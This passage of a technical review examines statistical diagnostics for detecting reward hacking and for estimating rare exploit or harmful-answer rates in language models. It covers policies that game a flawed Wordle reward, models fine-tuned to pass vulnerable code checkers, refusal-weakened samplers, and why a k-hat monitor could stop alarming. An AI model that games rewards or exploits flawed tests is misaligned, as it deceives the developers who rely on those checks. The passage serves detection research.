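The table shows that this happened. The sum of the weights can't exceed the largest weight times the ESS, expressed as a number of games. For the late-solving hacker, the ESS is below 10 games, so the weights add up to less than 640 and average less than 0.32. The same calculation gives an average below 0.08 for the withdrawn hacker. Both averages should be 1, so the logs miss most of what these two policies do.

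### A control matched on weight variance

An ESS of zero could simply reflect how far the hackers had moved from A. Roussel therefore looked for a benign policy at the same distance, measured by the variance of the importance weights. This meant changing the sampling temperature of the benign drift policy until its weight variance was between half and twice the hacker's, and checking that it still played well.

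Changing the temperature to match variance failed to produce a suitable control for the strong and light hackers. Temperatures of 2.0 to 2.2 matched the strong hacker's variance, but the solve rate dropped to between 0.24 and 0.28, compared with about 0.63 for A in the same test. Even a temperature of 2.6 didn't bring the variance close enough to the light hacker's. For the late-solving hacker, a temperature of 0.8 gave a variance ratio of 0.84, and the resulting control was clearly benign, with a truth score of 0.347 against 0.256 for A.

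Roussel then divided the logs into 20 subsets and computed six diagnostics on each. ESS, the entropy of the weights and the share of the total weight in the top 1% of games separated the two policies perfectly, and the estimated flawed reward separated them partly. The largest weight and the variance tended to be higher for the control.

Separating the policies wasn't enough to pass. A diagnostic also had to follow the gap between the estimated flawed reward and the estimated truth score more closely than it followed distance. Ignoring signs, its correlation with the gap had to exceed its correlation with the weight variance by 0.15:

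| Diagnostic | Correlation with the gap | Required |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Weight in the top 1% of games | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Estimated flawed reward | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Largest weight | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Variance of the weights | 0.10 | 1.15 |

None of the six diagnostics passed, but the test was too weak to settle the question. Two needed a correlation above 1 to pass, which is impossible. The near misses are within the noise, since a correlation of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.19 with 20 data points, or 0.13 with 40. Roussel also points out that the hacker's gap was estimated with the unstable weights, so ESS may follow the gap only because the same weights affect both.

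Matching on variance didn't equalise distance either. ESS as a fraction of the sample size is 1 / (1 + variance/mean²), where the mean is the average weight. The hacker had the lower ESS across the subsets even though its variance was usually lower too, which is possible only if its average weight was also lower. The logs therefore covered less of the hacker's behaviour than of the control's. The three perfect separations may reflect only this remaining difference in distance.

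### The share of guesses at the floor

The share of guesses at the exploration floor did rank the policies from benign to hacked. It was at most 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the degraded and withdrawn ones, and 15% or 16% for the certified hackers. The benign improver had an ESS of 0.03, but only 1% of its guesses were at the floor. It played very differently from A overall, but nearly always chose words that were plausible under A.

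The floor share is related to the tail of the ratio because guessing a word at the floor can produce a very large ratio. If a policy gives such a word a probability of 0.5, the ratio for that guess is about 520. The floor share measures how often a policy makes these guesses, but not how large the ratio for a whole game becomes.

The ordering may be largely due to how Roussel built the policies. The ancestor, A and the benign improver all learned from a solver that favours words consistent with earlier feedback, whereas the hackers' teacher tended to avoid words that could be the answer. The hackers would naturally learn to make guesses that A rarely makes. The degraded policy didn't hack anything, yet its score is also much closer to the hackers' than to the benign policies'.

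Roussel suggests that the pattern could fail for a hacked policy that uses only words that are plausible under A, or for a benign policy that systematically prefers words that are implausible under A. Roussel built neither and doesn't know whether such policies can exist in this game, but the second seems possible. A strong Wordle player may deliberately guess a word that earlier feedback has ruled out, because its letters help narrow down the remaining candidates.

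For ordinary language models, flattery would be an example of the first case, and a model honestly tuned to answer in Welsh would be an example of the second.

### What k-hat would have added

Roussel doesn't report k-hat or any other tail index, though the logged ratios would be enough to compute one. With 2,000 games, Pareto smoothing would use the 134 largest weights, and a k-hat of up to about 0.70 would be acceptable.

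If each policy's weights were log-normal with the same ESS, k-hat would be roughly 0.1 for the benign drift, 0.2 for the sixth training run, 0.5 for the degraded policy and 0.7 for the benign improver. The certified and withdrawn hackers would probably be well above 1. If these guesses are right, k-hat would have ranked the policies much as ESS did and would have been no better at distinguishing distance from hacking. Multiplying all the weights by a constant also doesn't change k-hat, so it couldn't have revealed that the withdrawn hacker's weights averaged less than 0.08.

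The experiment could still have used the length-matched comparison from the previous section to show whether the hackers' largest weights were more extreme than the overall spread of their weights would suggest. But with 134 weights in the tail, it could reliably detect only differences in k of about 0.6 or more when k is near 0.7.

Even a clear difference in k-hat would have been hard to generalise. All the hackers exploited the same flawed reward and learned to do so by imitation, and the ratio measurements come from a single seed. The floor from random exploration limits the ratio for one guess to about 1,040, so the hackers' weights could have been more extreme without it. A game has at most six guesses, so the experiment can't show how the measures behave over thousands of tokens.

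The ratios also compare each policy with A rather than with the model it started from. The hackers were trained from an earlier model that A was also trained from, so some of the difference comes from A's own training. If the original Qwen model had been the base, even the honest solvers would probably have had enormous ratios, because that model played poorly.

*Steering RL Training* provides a more suitable pair of models. It trained one model in a coding environment with a loophole, and a baseline in a version without one. The first model learned the hack through reinforcement learning, after about 80 to 100 training steps, without needing to imitate examples. An analyst could compute k-hat for both models against their shared starting point, using checkpoints with equal KL divergence and answers of similar length. The experiment would need several seeds and more than one loophole to distinguish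 an effect of hacking from an accident of one training run.

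## Ratios used to estimate rare exploits and rare failures

Researchers also use probability ratios between related models to estimate how often a model does something very rare. They sample texts from a second model that does it often, then reweight them to match the target model. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the target, the weight is the inverse ratio 1/w. When failures aren't too rare, researchers can check these estimates by counting failures directly, so the studies show how heavy tails affect estimates on real text.

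### Exploit rates from a fine-tuned copy

The research group EleutherAI wanted to detect a model's growing tendency to exploit flawed tests before the exploits became frequent. The team generated 1,200 coding problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem came with a vulnerable checker, a secure checker and a hint about the flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the vulnerable checker and failed the secure one. The subject model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. The team taught it to exploit by supervised fine-tuning, which gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning, and saved checkpoints during training.

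A second copy of the model, the donor, supplied the texts. The team fine-tuned it on examples of the exploits to be monitored, without reasoning. When the donor then reasoned before answering, it still exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention. The team put the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the subject's reasoning and let the subject continue. Because the fine-tuning did not directly train the donor's reasoning, the team hoped these openings would be fairly natural for the subject.

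For one problem, the estimate is

exploit rate ≈ average over attempts of E · p(prefix) / q(prefix),

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if not, p is the subject's probability of writing the prefix, and q is the donor's. The team then averages over problems. The subject writes everything after the prefix itself, so those later tokens have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the weight.

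To check the estimates, the team also sampled up to 64 answers per problem without any prefix:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
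| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

(EleutherAI gives the last column as 0.0017 and 0.0029 for checkpoints 6 and 25, which doesn't match its own rates.)

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000. The measured rate is rough, since it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain so large a gap. The last three estimates are within a factor of four of the measured rates, but all three exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. E is at most 1, so an estimate of 1.4 means the weights averaged at least 1.4 when they should have averaged about 1. By then, the exploits were also common enough to count directly.

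The formula is unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions would be correct, but early in training it nearly always gave too low a figure. EleutherAI attributes this to the very heavy tail of the weights. The donor rarely generates the prefixes that most often lead the subject to an exploit, so the sample hardly ever includes these prefixes, which would carry enormous weights. Each early estimate typically depended on between one and ten successful exploits.

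EleutherAI found what the donor was missing by searching the reasoning behind the subject's own exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code that passed the flawed checker. The donor's prefixes stated an intention to exploit from the start, so they steered the subject away from this kind of reasoning. EleutherAI reports neither ESS nor k-hat, but as with other missed regions, the average weight over all the donor's prefixes, successful or not, would have been a better check than either.

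### The effect of prefix length

A longer prefix steers the subject more strongly, but each extra token also multiplies the weight by another ratio. EleutherAI measured how natural the prefixes were, and how often they led to an exploit, at the first checkpoint:

| Source of the prefix | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploit rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploit rate, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
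| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from another model (Qwen 3 8B) | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

Shorter prefixes generally gave higher estimates when they produced any exploits, but at early checkpoints the team sometimes needed longer prefixes to produce any. The Qwen donor was especially hard to use because it usually started reasoning about exploits only halfway through or later. Prefixes that included everything up to that point were often more than 1,000 words long, which made the estimates extremely variable, so the team started the prefix where the exploit-related reasoning began.

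The table gives log-probabilities under the subject only, but the spread of the weights depends on the difference between the subject's and the donor's log-probabilities. A 100-word prefix is improbable under any model, including the donor that wrote it. The table does show that the related donor's prefixes were much more probable under the subject than the alternatives were.

### A poor estimate with a useful trend

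EleutherAI also tested whether the change in the estimates over the first few checkpoints could predict which kinds of exploit the model would learn. For each kind, the team fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as a score to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that an exploit type that emerged scores higher than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. With data up to about checkpoint 14, the related donor reached 1.00, the Qwen donor 0.82 and the Claude-written prefixes 0.52. With data only up to about checkpoint 5, the figures were 0.90, 0.63 and 0.27. The log-probability of example exploits, a simpler measure that needs no sampling, did no better than guessing.

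EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy. All six positive cases came from the exploit-trained model, but so did only two of the ten negatives. The other eight came from control models that had never trained on exploits. Telling a model that is learning to exploit from one that is learning something else is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in a single run. The chance of ranking both of the exploit-trained model's negatives below its six positives by luck is 1 in 28, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. It is also unclear how far the model had to generalise, because the post describes the training and test exploits as separate but in one passage gives the test problems as the training data.

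The pooled estimates in the first table are also a reason for caution. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. A line through the logarithms of the first three estimates has a slope of 1.6 with a standard error of 3.2, so the slope could easily have been negative.

Estimates with large errors can still show the correct trend. If the sampler misses 99.999% of the exploit probability at every checkpoint, the logarithm of the estimate is wrong by the same amount each time, so the slope is correct. EleutherAI instead suggests that the estimates followed the probability of deliberate exploits, which was rising from the start even though accidental ones were still more common. Such a trend could be useful for monitoring, but only for kinds of exploit the developer already knows about and can use to train a donor.

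### Samplers that stay close to the target

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampler much closer to the model being studied. It estimates the probability that a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, which is often small but not zero. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

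The sampler is the target model with its internal activations shifted to weaken its tendency to refuse. Two adjustments limit the importance weights. The first mixes the target's token probabilities into the sampler's at every step. If the target's share of the mixture is α, no token can have a ratio above 1/α. These limits multiply across tokens, so the guarantee is weak for long answers. With α = 0.5, the limit after 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The second adjustment therefore switches to the unmodified target after a set number of tokens, which makes all later ratios 1. Switching after ten tokens lowers the limit to 1,024. EleutherAI's prefixes work in the same way, but without the mixing.

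Angell and colleagues tried random settings for the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests. They then picked the settings whose distribution came closest to the ideal one, which is the target's own distribution over harmful answers. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the target. The chosen settings gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths they tried, for every model.

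The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. The comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it is weak evidence about much rarer events. For one request the method gave 5 × 10⁻¹², and for a reworded version of it 0.0015. Direct sampling supported the high estimates for reworded requests, but it can't check a figure as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which the method could also produce by missing a route to a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues judged their samplers by error against direct counts rather than by ESS or k-hat.

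Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do use ESS, as feedback while training the sampler. They change the target model's weights to make an event more common, and penalise the KL divergence from the target. Their formula for the variance of the estimate shows which part of the ratio matters:

variance = (μ² / N) · ((1 − r)/r + χ²/r).

Here μ is the event's probability under the target, r is its probability under the sampler, and N is the number of texts. The χ² term is a chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions over texts in which the event occurs. With r = 0.5 and χ² = 1, 1,000 texts give a relative standard error of about 5%, however small μ is. The sampler can make every event text far more probable without harming the estimate, as long as it raises their probabilities by similar factors. For this purpose, an analyst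 should therefore compute k-hat from the weights of the event texts alone.

During training, the penalty increases when ESS is below a target and decreases when ESS is above it. Yang and colleagues warn that ESS can remain high even when χ² is arbitrarily large, if the sample contains no texts from one of the routes to the event. They also tried penalising χ² directly, but the KL penalty gave steadier weights. The sampler rarely generates the texts that contribute most to χ², so estimates from its own samples tend to understate χ² most when coverage is worst.

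They tested the method on 319 events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. Most were the appearance of a particular token, so they could compute an accurate reference value from the model's next-token probabilities. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in the small model GPT-2, they measured how many texts it took to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. The method needed about 350 texts of 10 tokens or 1,100 of 50 tokens, compared with about 90 million for direct sampling. Even counting the sampler's training, the saving was more than 800-fold. However, 50-token texts are much shorter than the answers in EleutherAI's study.

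Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid ratios between models altogether in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by generating every token from the target model. At intervals, they copy partial answers that look likely to lead to the event, split each one's probability weight among its copies, and drop some of the other answers. The weights always add up to 1. Bad guesses about which answers are promising make the estimate less efficient but don't bias it.

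### Reweighting or extrapolating

The likelihood ratio between a model and its fine-tuned version can also show which direction to shift a sampler. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study models fine-tuned to write more secure code. At each step, they subtract the later model's token log-probabilities from the earlier model's, multiply the difference by a number α, add the result to the earlier model's log-probabilities and renormalize. Setting α to −1 gives the later model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values shift the sampler beyond the earlier model, in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, and large enough values make insecure code common.

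The method first measures the KL divergence at many values of α, which requires no judgements about the code, and uses it to choose a value α* where failures are frequent but not yet near their maximum. It then draws 1,024 answers there, judges each one, and makes two estimates. One reweights the failures by the usual probability ratio. The other extrapolates:

log P(α) ≈ log P(α*) + (α − α*) · (average score of the failures),

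where P is the failure rate and a failure's score is the rate at which its log-probability increases with α. The average score over all possible failures is exactly the slope of log P at α*, so a single batch gives both a point and a direction. The extrapolation then assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way to the target.

Across 41 targets, 37 of the extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Both estimates worked well on single expressions, where failures take one form. Function bodies can fail in several ways, and there the result depended on coverage, which is the share of the target's failing programs that also appeared in the amplified samples. The table gives six of the twelve function-body targets:

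| Failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolated / counted | Reweighted / counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.0072 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate is about 80 times too low, but its 95% interval is only 0.008 to 0.02. The interval comes from resampling the same batch, so it doesn't account for failures that never appeared in that batch. Coverage would have indicated the problem, but calculating it requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace. Reichherzer and colleagues report no ESS or k-hat for these weights. As a cross-check, they look for disagreement between the two estimates, which an auditor can compute.

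They also moved the sampler further from the target to see when reweighting fails. With α raised by 2, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three. With α raised by 3, the median error hardly changed, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the smaller shift, a single text had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate, and that text was missing from the new sample.

Smoothing the weights could not have restored the missing text, and it might have made the earlier, accurate estimate worse by shrinking that text's weight. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022), a paper on Bayesian models of differential equations, states that in general no modification of the ratios can correct for a sampler that is too far from its target. None of the language-model studies tested Pareto smoothing, but their failures mostly came from missing texts, which suggests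 that choosing a closer sampler matters more than smoothing.

On one task, where more than half of the amplified answers failed, extrapolation would have given rates 11 and 71 times too high, while reweighting gave rates within 6% of the counts. The method now gives no estimate in such cases. On single expressions, it needed far fewer judged answers than reweighting with the selection procedure of Angell and colleagues (14,300 in total, compared with 56,100). But the two generated nearly the same number of answers, because the method's first step generates many that nobody has to judge.

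In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri found a similar advantage for extrapolation. They interpolated between Qwen 3 4B and a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, measured how often each intermediate model complied with harmful requests, and fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates. The method identified requests with a small but nonzero compliance rate using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it worked better than reweighting answers from the modified model.

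Self-normalised weights did worse than plain ones in these tests. A likely reason is that self-normalising divides by the total weight, which is badly estimated because refusals make up nearly all of the target model's answers but are rare in the modified model's.

### Following k-hat across checkpoints

A series of k-hat values might similarly be easier to defend than a single value. No published work appears to have tracked k-hat across a language model's checkpoints to look for reward hacking.

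Parts of this have precedents. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks ESS step by step as a model moves away from the version that generated its training texts. With Qwen3-1.7B, ESS fell below half at step 11, just as importance sampling began to go wrong. A calculation that assumed normal log-ratios had put ESS's fall below half three steps later. The paper on differential equations recomputes k-hat as its numerical solver becomes more accurate, and treats a stable value as an additional safeguard. But the solver approaches a fixed answer, whereas a model in training may keep moving away from its base.

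A series of k-hat readings across checkpoints would remove some errors if the analyst scores the same base texts each time, because the prompts and lengths stay fixed and the readings share much of their sampling noise. Distance would still affect the series, since k-hat tends to rise with the KL divergence whether or not the model is learning to hack. It would be more defensible to track the gap between k-hat and its matched log-normal value, and compare it with the gap in a benign run at the same KL divergence.

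Fixed base texts may also contain no hacks, in which case the series would never respond to them. Fresh texts from each checkpoint avoid this but create a different problem. Suppose, as before, that the base model writes a hack in one answer out of 10,000, and that log-ratios vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. For 10,000 answers from each checkpoint, calculation gives roughly:

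| Answers with the hack | Typical ratio of a hack | Average ratio | k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 500 | 26 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 |

The fit uses the 300 largest ratios. While hacks are a minority of those 300, they make the tail look very heavy. Once hacks make up more than 3% of all answers, all 300 ratios come from hacks, and k-hat describes only how much the hacks differ from one another. A monitor that raised an alarm when k-hat was high would therefore stop raising it as the hack became more common, and widely spaced checkpoints could miss the peak in k-hat. The average ratio keeps rising in this example, so it would be worth recording alongside k-hat, although in long texts a few extreme values could make it very noisy.
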